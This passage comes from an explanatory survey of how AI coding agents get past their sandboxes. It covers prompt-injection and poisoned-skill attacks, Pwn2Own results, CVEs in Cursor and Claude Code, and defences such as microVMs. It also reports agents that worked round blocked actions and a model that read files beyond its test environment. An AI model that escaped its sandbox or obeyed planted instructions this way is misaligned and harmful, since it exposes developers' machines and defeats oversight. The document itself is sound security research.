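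Yang and colleagues regard their rates as a lower bound because they presented the command in only one simple way. Other wording might succeed more often, but other test conditions favoured the attacker. A skill is supposed to contain instructions, and the developer's request pointed the agents towards it, so the agents had more reason to obey than if they had found the same text on a web page. Gemini CLI also ran on Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's lighter models. It normally asks the user to confirm commands, which is partly why Huang and colleagues rated it as only a medium risk, but Yang and colleagues had switched that protection off.

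### A security review that ran the attacker's program

In July 2026 the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, demonstrated an attack on coding agents during a security review. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf altered a copy of an open-source library so that a harmful program looked like part of the project's own security checks. They then asked Claude Code and Codex to review the library's security. The agents ran the program as part of the review, without asking the developer.

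Both tools were in modes where an AI system decides which actions need a person's approval, so the attack had to get past both the agent and this check. It needed no skill files or special settings, and the planted instructions were in ordinary documentation of the kind that agents often read.

Milanov and Khlaaf developed the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it also worked unchanged on Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In some runs, the newer Claude models noticed that something was wrong with the planted files but ran the program anyway.

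The institute says it repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but doesn't say how many attempts failed. The demonstration shows that such an attack can work on widely used tools, but not how often it succeeds. The test ended once the program had run, and Milanov and Khlaaf did not combine the attack with a sandbox escape.

In its summary of the research, the AI Now Institute concludes that nobody can fix the problem within the model, and advises against letting an agent read untrusted material if it can also run arbitrary code. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI agreed that training cannot remove the weakness, but blamed the practice of giving one process untrusted text, the power to run commands and access to a sensitive system, with only an AI classifier to guard it. The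 institute is right that training offers no guarantee, though OpenAI's results suggest that it can make a given attack much less likely to succeed.

### Are success rates falling?

Known attacks are succeeding less often. Gray Swan, which runs competitions in attacking AI systems, maintains a benchmark of about 1,800 prompt injections that worked on several models. They cover coding, using other tools and controlling a computer through its screen. The usual measure is the chance that at least one of fifteen attempts succeeds, averaged over the scenarios. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

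Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published the same month, reports a rate of 1.0% on nearly the same set of attacks, compared with 6.5% for Fable 5. In the coding scenarios alone, Fable 5.1's rate was 0.3%.

A fixed set of attacks can make a model look safer than it is, because a real attacker can change an attack that fails. Anthropic therefore also reports tests with Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains to find weaknesses. Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan recently built a stronger version of Shade. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, with the number of scenarios breached at least once in brackets. The last column shows the results with an added safeguard that checks what the agent reads for signs of injection. All the models used extended reasoning.

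| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

The stronger attacker breached Sonnet 5 in 36 of the 40 scenarios, though the model had looked almost immune to the earlier one. A low score may therefore reflect a weak attacker as much as a resistant model. The safeguard helped all four models, though it helped Sonnet 5 only a little, and the attacker still succeeded at least once in most scenarios.

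Fable 5.1's results are harder to interpret because a filter passes requests related to cybersecurity to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. All the stronger attacker's successes against Fable 5.1 came through the older model, and none came in the roughly 2,800 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The new model may be very robust, or the filter may have left it with milder attacks. The combined rate matters more to users because the product they get includes both models.

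These tests are deliberately harsh. Gray Swan trained Shade on the same 40 scenarios it then attacked, whereas a real attacker rarely knows exactly how a developer has set up an agent. Two hundred attempts on one person would also probably attract attention. The results show what a well-prepared attacker might achieve, but would greatly overstate the danger of an average malicious document.

Newer models aren't always more robust. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and noted comparable setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. The September results improve on both companies' earlier models, so attack success rates are probably falling overall, with some reversals. There is no good evidence yet that these rates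 are becoming negligible against an attacker who adapts.

None of these tests measured a complete sandbox escape, which also needs a program outside the sandbox to act on the result. If the model complied 1% of the time and the outside program acted in half of those cases, the attack would succeed in 0.5% of attempts.

### How small rates add up

An attacker can try many times, or put the same text where many agents will read it. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, meaning the outcome of one doesn't change the odds of the others. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

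| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65.1% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Real attempts are not independent, and assuming that they are can cause a large error. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported test results for Claude Opus 4.6 controlling a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would pass 99% within 30 attempts, but the measured figure after 200 attempts was 78.6%.

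The coding tests show the same pattern. With the safeguard on, the earlier version of Shade succeeded in 2.05% of its attempts on Fable 5.1. If every attempt independently had that chance of success, 200 attempts per scenario would breach about 39 of the 40 scenarios, but Shade breached 18. Some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, so the successes are concentrated in those, while the hardest may withstand hundreds of attempts. The formula therefore tends to overstate how much repeated attempts help against a single target.

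The average number of victims is more reliable to calculate, because it doesn't depend on whether the attacks succeed independently of each other. If 1,000 developers' agents read a planted text that works 0.1% of the time, it will compromise one of them on average. Dependence affects only how the victims are distributed. For example, the text might fail on every agent that uses one model and work on many that use another. A success rate low enough to reassure one developer may be too high for a company with thousands of developers.

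### Has anyone used these attacks on real users?

Researchers can demonstrate that an attack works and measure how often it succeeds in a particular test, but those results don't show how often anyone attacks real users. That also depends on whether criminals find the method worthwhile compared with, say, stealing passwords by email.

Neither Pillar's posts nor CISA's June record for the hook flaw includes a confirmed use of any of the seven flaws against a real user.

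This is less reassuring than it would be for an attack that leaves obvious traces. Cohen and colleagues point out that a developer's machine usually keeps no record connecting the file an agent writes to the program that picks it up. A victim might find that someone had stolen a password and never learn that a coding agent was involved.

People have, however, planted instructions for coding agents in real software. In May 2026 the maintainer of jqwik, a Java testing tool, added a hidden instruction telling agents to delete all jqwik tests and code. The maintainer was protesting against careless use of AI, according to a news report cited by the AI Now Institute. Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but the institute says other agents did not.

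Criminals have also published malicious skills. Yang and colleagues cite a study that examined 98,380 skills from public collections and confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 630. They also cite an industry investigation that found active campaigns spreading malware through one such collection. Attackers are therefore already trying to reach agents through files developers download, but these findings don't show how many developers installed the malicious skills or how many agents followed them.

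Huang and colleagues report that Microsoft's security response team considers hiding instructions in outside material one of the most common techniques in real incidents involving AI systems. They give no count, and the statement isn't specific to coding agents.

### Crossing the boundary without an attacker

An agent may also cross the boundary by mistake, or by going too far to finish its task. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 716 tasks in realistic software projects. Some tasks contained planted instructions, but others had no attacker and offered the agent a safe and a risky way to do the work. For example, an agent might reset an entire database when a small change would be enough.

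In tests by Hu and colleagues, even the best model caused a harmful safety violation in more than 54% of the tasks. That figure combines tasks with and without an attacker, so it doesn't show how often agents cause harm without one. The researchers also chose situations where mistakes were likely, and they did not test whether agents could affect the host.

OpenAI's tests are more relevant to sandboxes because they show what an agent does when something blocks it. In one test, a second model had just rejected the agent's request to act outside its sandbox. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the rejection in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying nearly the same command, while GPT-6 Astra never did. In another test, the agent met an obstacle such as an "access denied" message. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%.

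In at least one confirmed case, an agent has left its sandbox in this way. An outside tester saw Fable 5.1 use a sandbox weakness to read files beyond its test environment, and then found that Fable 5 had done the same. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. An agent looking for a way around a restriction could also find one of the trust handoffs Pillar described, such as by changing a project file that the editor later runs. The agent would be less likely than an attacker to put anything harmful in that file, but the sandbox would offer no more protection than it does against an attacker.

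## Have others found the same weakness?

Several other teams have found ways past the limits on coding agents, both in tools that Pillar tested and in Claude Code. Some of their attacks depended on a trust handoff, as most of Pillar's did. Others exploited ordinary programming errors in the sandbox, or took effect before the developer agreed to trust the project. In all of them, an attacker plants text or files, unlike in the Hugging Face incident, where OpenAI's models left a test environment on their own.

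### Three more flaws in Cursor's sandbox

The flaw most like Pillar's findings became public on 13 February, five months before them. According to GCVE's *Cursor sandbox escape via Git hooks* (2026), the agent could write Git settings and hooks that Cursor had not protected properly, and Git would later run them outside the sandbox. Cursor fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-26268, in version 2.5. Pillar's Git-folder attack worked in much the same way, using a location that Cursor's rules had missed, and Cursor fixed it in version 3.0. The GCVE entry doesn't say who found the earlier flaw, so that discovery may not be independent of Pillar's work.

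*DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026) describes two other flaws, which Cato AI Labs, part of the security company Cato Networks, reported to Cursor on 19 February. In the first, CVE-2026-50548, the sandbox let each command write to the folder it ran in. This was normally the project folder, but the agent could choose another, and Cursor allowed writes to that folder without checking it.

The second flaw, CVE-2026-50549, was in a check that Cursor made before the agent wrote a file. A project can contain links to files elsewhere on the disk, so Cursor tried to find the file's real location. Debian's *CVE-2026-50549*, a copy of the public description, explains that when this failed, Cursor fell back on the apparent location inside the workspace and wrote the file without asking. Either flaw could let the agent change files outside the workspace, including part of the sandbox, and later commands would run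 without restrictions.

Cursor rejected the reports on 23 February. Its threat model, the set of attacks it commits to defend against, did not cover misuse of the outside services that developers connect to the agent, even legitimate ones such as a task tracker. Three days later, Cato appealed directly to Cursor's security team, which reopened both reports. Cursor 3.0 fixed both flaws on 2 April. Including the three that Pillar described, that release closed at least five ways out of the sandbox.

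Cato's flaws also received higher severity scores than Pillar's hook flaw. NVD's *CVE-2026-50548 Detail* gives 9.3, compared with 8.5 for the hook. (Ravia gives 9.8, probably on an older version of the scale.) The difference means little, because GitHub again rated similar attacks differently, treating Cato's as a network attack that needs no user interaction.

### Before the developer has trusted anything

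On 25 February 2026 Check Point Research, the research arm of another security company, disclosed flaws in how Claude Code opened a project. *CVE-2025-59536* (Jerry, 2026), a post on a personal security blog, reports that the vulnerability entry it is named after covers two ways for a project's configuration to inject commands and has a severity score of 8.7. A related entry, CVE-2026-21852, scored 5.3. It covers a flaw that let an attacker use the project's configuration to redirect Claude Code's traffic and capture an API key, a password that lets a program use Anthropic's models on a customer's account.

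In these flaws, the project's configuration took effect while Claude Code was opening the folder, before the developer had accepted the trust prompt. The attack did not depend on the model following a hidden instruction, so a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have stopped it. A sandbox around the agent's commands would not have stopped it either, because the agent had not yet run any.

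They also fall outside the dispute over who is responsible for a trusted folder. Anthropic rejected the GhostApproval report on the grounds that the developer takes on the risk by accepting the prompt, but that argument cannot apply to something that happens before the developer accepts it.

### What happened at Pwn2Own Berlin

Pwn2Own is a contest in which researchers attack current versions of widely used products on stage. The security company Trend Micro runs it through its Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of unknown flaws and passes them to the products' makers. The organisers added a category for coding agents to the Berlin contest, held on 14–16 May 2026.

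Childs (2026) explains in *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* that an attack had to start from something the contestant controlled, such as a web page or a project, and arise in a common use of a coding agent. The rules excluded some things that people often confuse with security flaws, including getting a model to produce forbidden text without crossing a security boundary, and attacks that needed the tool's unsafe or permission-less modes. The exclusion of those modes might well have made Pillar's attack on Antigravity's macOS rules ineligible, because the developer had to let the agent run commands without approval.

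*Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* reports that Compass Security, a Swiss company, won $40,000 on the first day for exploiting Codex with a single flaw (Childs, 2026). Childs lists two successful attacks on Cursor on the second day, which won $30,000 for Viettel Cyber Security and $15,000 for Compass Security. The table combines the results for all three days. A "collision" is an attack that worked but used a flaw that the maker already knew about or that someone had already used or disclosed.

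| Target | Attempts | New flaw | Collision | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Cursor | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Code and Claude Desktop | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Ten of the eleven attempts worked, but an ordinary attacker could not expect the same success rate, because teams arrive with attacks they have already tested and the organisers had to choose among a record number of submissions. The prize money doesn't measure severity, because later rounds pay less for the same achievement. Still, Childs reports that Compass Security got past Codex, Cursor and Claude Code within three days, using a flaw in Claude Code that had already come up in the contest. At least one team's methods therefore worked on more than one tool.

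An attack could also cross a security boundary without leaving a sandbox. The rules excluded misleading displays unless they concerned permission prompts, so a contestant could presumably win by tricking the developer into approving a harmful action. Childs names the type of weakness for only two of the five new flaws, which isn't enough to show how many were trust handoffs.

The organisers saw more of the private reports, and their diagnosis is close to Pillar's. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) traces the problems in all three coding tools to similar sources. The agents rely on common developer tools whose many abilities have become liabilities, and they ask users to accept risks that users may not be able to judge. This supports Pillar's diagnosis because other teams found the flaws shown at the contest.

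In another account of the contest, Trend Micro goes further and attributes every successful attack on an AI product to misplaced trust in an outside tool or protocol. That claim is too broad, because the company's staff could not attend every disclosure and were still evaluating some of the cases. Trend Micro also sells monitoring for developers' computers, which it recommends as a remedy in the same article.

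Researchers exploited Codex again at Pwn2Own Ireland on 6 October. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Pwn2Own Hackers Find 32 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities on Day One* (2026), Ikotas Labs used an argument injection, a flaw that lets an attacker's text change a command's arguments or options. Pillar's Codex finding also depended on a command's options, but OpenAI had fixed that flaw eight months before the contest. The magazine gives no further detail, so the two flaws may be in different parts of Codex.

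### The makers' own automated workflows

In August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented flaws in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas. The attacks targeted automated workflows on GitHub, where an agent might read and respond to each new bug report without supervision, rather than developers' own computers. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that a single bug report from a stranger could be enough for an attack, and that Novee found the flaws in the agent makers' own projects, running in their default configurations.

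Mynavi News (2026), a Japanese technology site, lists three flaws in Claude Code and one in each of the other tools:

| Tool | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Run code, read files and steal keys, depending on the flaw |
| Gemini CLI | Steal a GitHub access key from the program that had started the agent |
| Codex | Change a file of standing instructions that should have been read-only |

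The Gemini CLI flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.0. An attacker with the stolen key might have been able to alter Gemini CLI's source code and so reach the people who installed it. One of the Claude Code flaws was harder to use because the attacker also had to exploit an outside service. The makers fixed all five flaws before Novee published.

Novee's work adds most to what is known about Gemini CLI. Pillar had included the tool only because of the Docker daemon, but Novee found a weakness in software Google wrote, in a default setup.

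Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, calls all of these "trust-handoff failures". The label seems to be broader there than in Pillar's cases. The Codex flaw, for example, came from an ordinary bug in how Codex decided which files were read-only. But it also created a handoff, because Codex itself would later treat the file it had altered as legitimate instructions.

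### Attacks that contain no instruction

*Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (Qu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that, unlike most prompt injections, doesn't tell the agent to do anything. The researchers hid harmful code in the examples and configuration templates of a skill's documentation, where an agent might copy it during a normal task and then run it.

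The researchers used a language model to expand 81 starting examples into 1,070 malicious skills, then tested these on Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands, an open-source agent. Across eight combinations of tool and model, the code hidden in the skills got past the defences in 11.6% to 33.5% of cases. Explicit instructions never succeeded against the best-defended combination. Training a model to distrust instructions may therefore help less against an attack that looks like sample code.

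Removing the tool's own protections, such as its sandbox and permission rules, multiplied one model's rate of running the harmful code by 11.3 and left another's nearly unchanged. An automatic scan of the skill files caught 90.7% of the attacks, while 2.5% got past both the scan and the model's safety training. These figures are for agents that have already loaded the malicious skill, so they leave out the chance that the developer never downloads it.

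Some of the templates produce a poisoned configuration file for building or deploying the software. Codex's sandbox cannot distinguish such a file from a harmless one, because it checks only where the agent writes. The program that acts on the file may run weeks later, on a company's server rather than the sandboxed computer. Qu and colleagues reported their results to the makers of all four tools, which led to four confirmed security problems and two fixes.

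### Which cases are trust handoffs?

| Case | What failed | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor, CVE-2026-26268 | Git ran settings that the agent had written | Trust handoff |
| Cursor, CVE-2026-50548 | The sandbox accepted a folder that the agent had chosen | Sandbox bug |
| Cursor, CVE-2026-50549 | Cursor wrote the file even when its location check failed | Bug in the write check |
| Claude Code, CVE-2025-59536 and CVE-2026-21852 | A project's configuration took effect too early | Timing |
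| Novee's five flaws | Safeguards against risky actions could be bypassed | Handoffs and ordinary bugs |
| Poisoned skills | The agent copied harmful code from examples | Trust handoff if an outside program runs the result |
| Pwn2Own's five new flaws | Mostly undescribed in the results | Unclear |

Whether CVE-2026-50548 counts as a trust handoff is debatable. It fits a loose definition, because Cursor's own code, outside the sandbox, acted on a folder name that the agent had supplied. But that definition would cover almost any failure to check an agent's request, so the term would explain very little. The fix also differs, because Cursor could repair its folder check by itself, whereas Git and the Python extension were doing what their developers intended when they ran the agent's files.

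The comparison supports Pillar's main point that trust handoffs recur. Novee found them in other settings, and Trend Micro reached a similar conclusion from flaws other teams had discovered. The comparison gives less support to the impression that the sandbox itself nearly always holds. Both flaws Cato found were mistakes in how Cursor enforced its sandbox, and they were at least as serious as the handoff flaws. Pillar's "almost every case" may partly reflect what its researchers were looking for.

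### How the choice of targets distorts the picture

These findings can't be used to rank the tools, because researchers choose popular products and prizes also influence their choice. Berlin's coding-agent category offered only Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, so Gemini CLI and Antigravity were not targets. For the October contest, the organisers required most entrants to have already earned at least $15,000 from the Zero Day Initiative (Childs, 2026, *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026*). That rule favours established teams and perhaps their usual methods.

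A researcher who spends a month on a well-built sandbox and finds nothing will usually publish nothing. Pwn2Own lists failed attempts, but only for attacks that a team thought good enough to enter. The published cases can therefore show that a weakness recurs, but not how common it is. Chen and Lin's study of denylists is more useful on that question because they tested a large collection of lists, including those without gaps.

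The teams are also less independent than they appear. Trend Micro reports that all the contestants it asked had used language models in their work, many of them to look for flaws, and that the flaws in Codex and Claude Code resembled one another. Similar tools may have led different people to the same flaws. That is little comfort to developers, since criminals can use those tools too. All four attacks on Anthropic's products relied on flaws that others had already found. This might mean that few easy ones remained, but four attempts are far too few to tell.

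## What would close the gap?

No single defence covers all four of Pillar's failure modes. Cohen and colleagues recommend controls that the makers could adopt separately, most of which address one mode each. Other researchers run the whole agent in a virtual machine, which covers more modes. But the most convenient version of that setup still allows the failure Pillar found most often, in which a program on the host runs something from the project folder.

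### Rules that deny by default

Cohen and colleagues propose that every sandbox start with rules that block anything not explicitly allowed. This addresses the weakness in Antigravity's macOS sandbox, but ordinary builds fail until someone adds the permissions they need.

Wang and Zheng's Linux tool, Sandlock, suggests that tighter restrictions can work with only modest disruption. It relies on Landlock and seccomp, as Cursor does, and gives a command access only to the files and network addresses that the user has granted. Python, Node and two other common development tools ran under it unchanged once they had access to their temporary folders. Wang and Zheng have not yet tested less common tools systematically. Sandlock does not run on Linux kernels older than 6.12, because it could only apply weaker rules there.

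Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) compared six coding tools in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* and found that most either leave the sandbox off until the user turns it on or offer to rerun a blocked command without it.

### Protecting the files that other programs run

Even strict rules let the agent write in the project, so a second defence is to block writes to the project files that can make another program run code. The Zed editor does this for Git. Its sandbox has been on by default since version 1.14, and it stops the agent's commands from writing outside the project, changing Git's folder or using the network. The agent can ask the developer for wider permissions if it gives a reason, but it is not allowed to ask for write access to Git's folder, because it could then install hooks that run outside the sandbox.

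This rule doesn't depend on a tired developer giving the right answer. But it presumably also prevents the agent from making commits from its sandboxed terminal, since a commit writes to the same folder. Many developers would accept that, but a similar ban on changing build scripts would stop an agent from doing work that developers often ask for.

Zed says its sandbox covers the agent's terminal and its tool for fetching web pages, but not its file-editing tool, language servers or programs outside Zed. An agent could still add code that runs when the developer next builds the project in an ordinary terminal, or when a language server analyses it. It could also use hooks in a submodule, which is a Git project nested inside another. Cursor's list of protected files had a similar problem with Git data in unexpected places. Zed calls the list of remaining routes "almost endless", so protecting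 files only partly solves the problem of configuration that runs as code.

### Running helper programs under the agent's limits

A more thorough fix is to give the editor's helpers only the agent's permissions when they act on project files. In Pillar's Python finding, Cursor's extension would still have run the altered copy of Python, but the kernel would have blocked any change outside the workspace. This protection would work whichever file the agent had altered, so nobody would need a complete list of risky files.

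Cohen and colleagues recommend this only "where possible". The developer uses the same extension and may want it to install packages or debug a program with full rights. Other companies write many of the helpers, so Cursor or Google could not make the change alone. Cohen and colleagues also suggest limiting automatic discovery, in which an extension searches a project and runs what it finds. An extension that ran nothing until the developer chose a Python environment would at least stop the agent's code from running unnoticed.

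On Linux, a program can use Sandlock to confine each program it starts, which adds about 5 milliseconds. An editor could in principle start its helpers this way, but Wang and Zheng did not try this with editor extensions, and it is unclear how many would stop working.

### Asking first, and knowing who wrote the file

Cohen and colleagues also want coding tools to ask for the developer's explicit approval when an agent creates or changes something that the host will run automatically. Requiring approval would have interrupted the hook and editor-task attacks, but it would have done less against the Python attack unless the tool recognised a copy of Python as something the host runs.

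The drawback is another prompt, and developers already see too many. In the engineering post that Willison recommended in May, Anthropic reports that adding a sandbox to Claude Code cut the number of prompts by 84%. Developers are more likely to notice a warning about automation if it is one of the few prompts left. The warning should also show what will happen. In 31 of the 290 cases of misuse that Zhong and colleagues studied, part of the problem was a prompt that showed the user a command but not what it would do to their files.

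An approval is also useless if the approved item changes before the tool acts on it. Zed describes a case where the user approves access to a folder and the agent then replaces the folder with a link to another location. The swap must happen within a few hundred microseconds, but an attacker can keep trying. Zed's sandbox detects the swap and does not run the command.

Anthropic made a simple improvement of this kind after three reports that Claude Code ran code before the user had agreed to anything. Claude Code now reads a project's settings only after the user accepts the trust prompt. This protects developers who decline the prompt, but it doesn't address files the agent writes later.

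A record of who wrote each file could make prompts rarer. Cohen and colleagues recommend that tools distinguish files the user created from those that came with the project and those the agent wrote. An editor could then run the developer's own tasks without asking and prompt only for tasks the agent wrote. The tool would have to watch the file system to keep this record, because agents often change files through the commands they run. The distinction would also become less useful as agents write more of the code, since a warning about agent-written files would eventually apply to most of a project. Cohen and colleagues give no results for any tool that works this way.

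### Closing access to daemons

The fix for the Docker finding is to block the agent's connection to the daemon, as Codex now does by default. But the agent then can't start containers, which some developers need it to do. Docker's *Why MicroVMs* describes how the company's Docker Sandboxes product avoids this problem. Each agent session has its own virtual machine with a private Docker daemon, so the agent can start containers without reaching the daemon on the host.

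A rule that covers only Docker would be too narrow. Cohen and colleagues name build daemons, language servers, phone emulators and local databases among the programs on a developer's machine that could act for an agent in the same way. It is safer to block all such local connections by default and allow only the ones a task needs.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, had a similar problem with internet access. It could contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make Cowork upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on that service, even though the sandbox worked as designed. Anthropic concluded that approving an address grants everything the service behind it can do, which is also true of approving a connection to a daemon. It now blocks requests to its service that do not carry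 the session's own credentials.

### Giving the agent its own machine

A microVM replaces most of these separate rules with one boundary. The agent's commands run under a second kernel, so they never make requests directly to the host's kernel. A command running under Linux can't use a macOS feature that was left unblocked by mistake. The agent could attack the host's kernel only by first breaking out of the program that runs the virtual machine, which is a much smaller target.

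*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes a microVM for coding agents on Macs. A developer types one command in a project folder, and a small Linux virtual machine starts with that folder inside it and Claude Code already installed. A program on the host adds the developer's Anthropic credentials to the agent's requests, so the agent doesn't normally hold them. SideKernel passed 19 of 23 tests of convenience features such as file sharing, the same number as Docker Sandboxes, while three similar tools passed 12 each. Prasakis wrote the tests as well as SideKernel, and nobody has formally reviewed SideKernel's security.

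*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) takes a stricter approach on Linux. Its virtual machine has no network card, and commands, connections, passwords and finished work all pass through a few channels controlled by the host, where a separate program approves and signs each one. Ghosh had a recent reason to remove the network card. In September, OpenAI reported that an agent in training had reached an outside chatbot through the internet's address lookup system (DNS), which its network filter did not cover.

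Tracekit Box passed all 13 of its end-to-end checks, which were scripted attempts to misuse particular channels. Ghosh points out that nobody has yet told a capable agent to try to escape. Separate tests with deliberately malformed input found nine flaws, all of which Ghosh fixed. The worst could have sent a real password to the wrong site. At Anthropic, too, the established virtual machines and kernel filters held while the company's own network proxy failed. New code around a microVM may well be weaker than the microVM.

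### What does the separation cost?

Neither paper measures the slowdown. Prasakis did not test speed, and Ghosh reports only that the 13 checks took 28.5 seconds, including downloading and starting the system. Several checks include deliberate waits, so this is not a start-up time. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) reports that Firecracker, the microVM software that Tracekit Box uses, takes about 125 milliseconds to start and adds 3 megabytes of memory per machine. Wang and Zheng estimate a similar start-up time of 100 milliseconds.

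Developers may wait much longer for the software inside the sandbox. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a container that had to download its software took 17.4 seconds to become ready, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the layer with the packages the code needed. Restoring a saved copy of a container's memory, with one large package already loaded, took less than half a second. But preparing everything in advance is difficult, because in 30.8% of the 6,833 agent sessions they examined, the agent began using new packages after its first step. A developer who keeps one machine open all day would face most of these delays only once.

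Anthropic found other problems when it put Cowork in a virtual machine. If the machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working, so the company moved the agent's main program outside and kept only code execution inside. Customers' security software also could not monitor activity inside the machine. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, which it admits is not the same as live monitoring.

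Sandlock is the lighter alternative. In Wang and Zheng's measurements, a simple command took about 6 milliseconds in total, 44 times faster than in Docker, and a database ran at normal speed. Sandlock also lets a developer split a task into stages so that, for example, the stage that reads private data has no network access. However, it shares the host's kernel, and Wang and Zheng say it does not protect against kernel flaws. They recommend a microVM for running hostile code from many customers on one machine.

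### When the project folder is shared or copied back

SideKernel shares the project folder with the host in both directions so that the developer sees the agent's edits immediately. The developer's editor also reads those edits, so the trust handoff remains. Against Pillar's most common failure mode, a microVM with a shared folder is therefore little better than the sandboxes the researchers got past.

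Docker's *Security model* warns that when Docker Sandboxes shares a folder directly, the agent's changes appear immediately on the host, including changes to files that run automatically during normal development. Docker advises developers to review changes before running any modified code, and to check Git hooks separately because Git's usual list of changes does not show them.

The alternative is to give the agent a copy of the project. In Docker's clone mode, the agent cannot write to the host's copy. Tracekit Box also works on a copy and returns the agent's work as a patch, a list of proposed changes. The signing program decides whether to accept each file, and files that control automation, such as editor tasks, need the developer's explicit consent. Programs on the host cannot act on what the agent writes while it is working.

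The handoff still happens when the developer accepts the changes, but someone can now stop it first. How much this helps depends on how well the changes are reviewed. Tracekit Box also identifies sensitive files from a list, which can have gaps like those in Cursor's list. Working on a copy is also less convenient, because the developer cannot try each edit in their own editor as the agent makes it.

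### Holding changes until someone has looked at them

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS to provide this kind of review without a virtual machine. It grew out of their study of 290 public reports of misuse from February 2024 to March 2026. Prompt injection played a part in only 21 of them. Far more often, the model did something the user had not intended. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% involved losses that nobody could fully recover.

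YoloFS is a Linux file system that sits between the agent and the disk. When the agent changes a file, YoloFS stores the new version separately. The agent sees its own changes, but the real files stay as they were until the user accepts the changes. After each command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed, so the agent can go back if something looks wrong. Reading a password cannot be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent reads files outside the project.

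Zhong and colleagues tested this on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage, such as a code formatter that deleted documentation. Claude Code alone let the damage happen in 10 of them. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight and accepted it in three, and the user's real files remained intact in all 11. On 112 ordinary tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it, and needed 0.4 responses from the user per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it. The speed of reading and writing large files was within 2% of normal.

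These are good results for accidents, but the evidence about trust handoffs is indirect. YoloFS should stop the host's editor from acting on an agent's file before the user commits, because the editor still reads the old version, but Zhong and colleagues did not test this. Their projects had at most 41 lines of code, which made odd changes easy to spot, and the damage was mostly deleted or overwritten files. A planted task might look more like the three cases that Claude Code accepted. In one of them, it judged overwritten settings to be "safe and expected". An agent following an attacker's instructions also has no reason to undo its own work, so the user would have to notice the problem.

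One review at the end of a session is still easier to do carefully than dozens of separate approvals. On Linux, Sandlock similarly lets the user keep the changes for inspection, accept them or discard them.

### How much of this rests on tests?

In the table, "tested" means somebody checked the effect in an experiment or an attack, and "reasoned" means the effect follows from how the defence works.

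| Defence | Gaps in denylists | Configuration that runs as code | Lists of safe commands | Daemons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny by default | Yes (tested) | No | Limits the damage (reasoned) | If the rules cover local connections (reasoned) |
| Protected project files | No | Partly (tested) | No | No |
| Helpers under the agent's limits | No | Yes (reasoned) | No | No |
| Asking before automation runs | No | Partly (reasoned) | No | No |
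| Recording who wrote a file | No | Supports other checks (reasoned) | No | No |
| Judging a command by its effects | No | Little (reasoned) | Mostly (tested) | No |
| Blocking daemons | No | No | No | Yes (reasoned) |
| MicroVM with a shared folder | Yes (reasoned) | No | Outside the folder (reasoned) | With a private daemon (reasoned) |
| MicroVM with a copy of the project | Yes (reasoned) | Partly (reasoned) | Yes, until the changes return (reasoned) | With a private daemon (reasoned) |
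| Staged changes | For file changes (reasoned) | Until the user commits (reasoned) | Mostly, for file changes (tested) | No |

The testing is fairly limited. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks of Sandlock, each on a single example. The evidence on protected files comes only from Pillar's attacks on Cursor, and only the tests of Caper looked at judging a command by its effects. Tracekit Box's checks concerned its own channels, so they don't settle any of the entries here.

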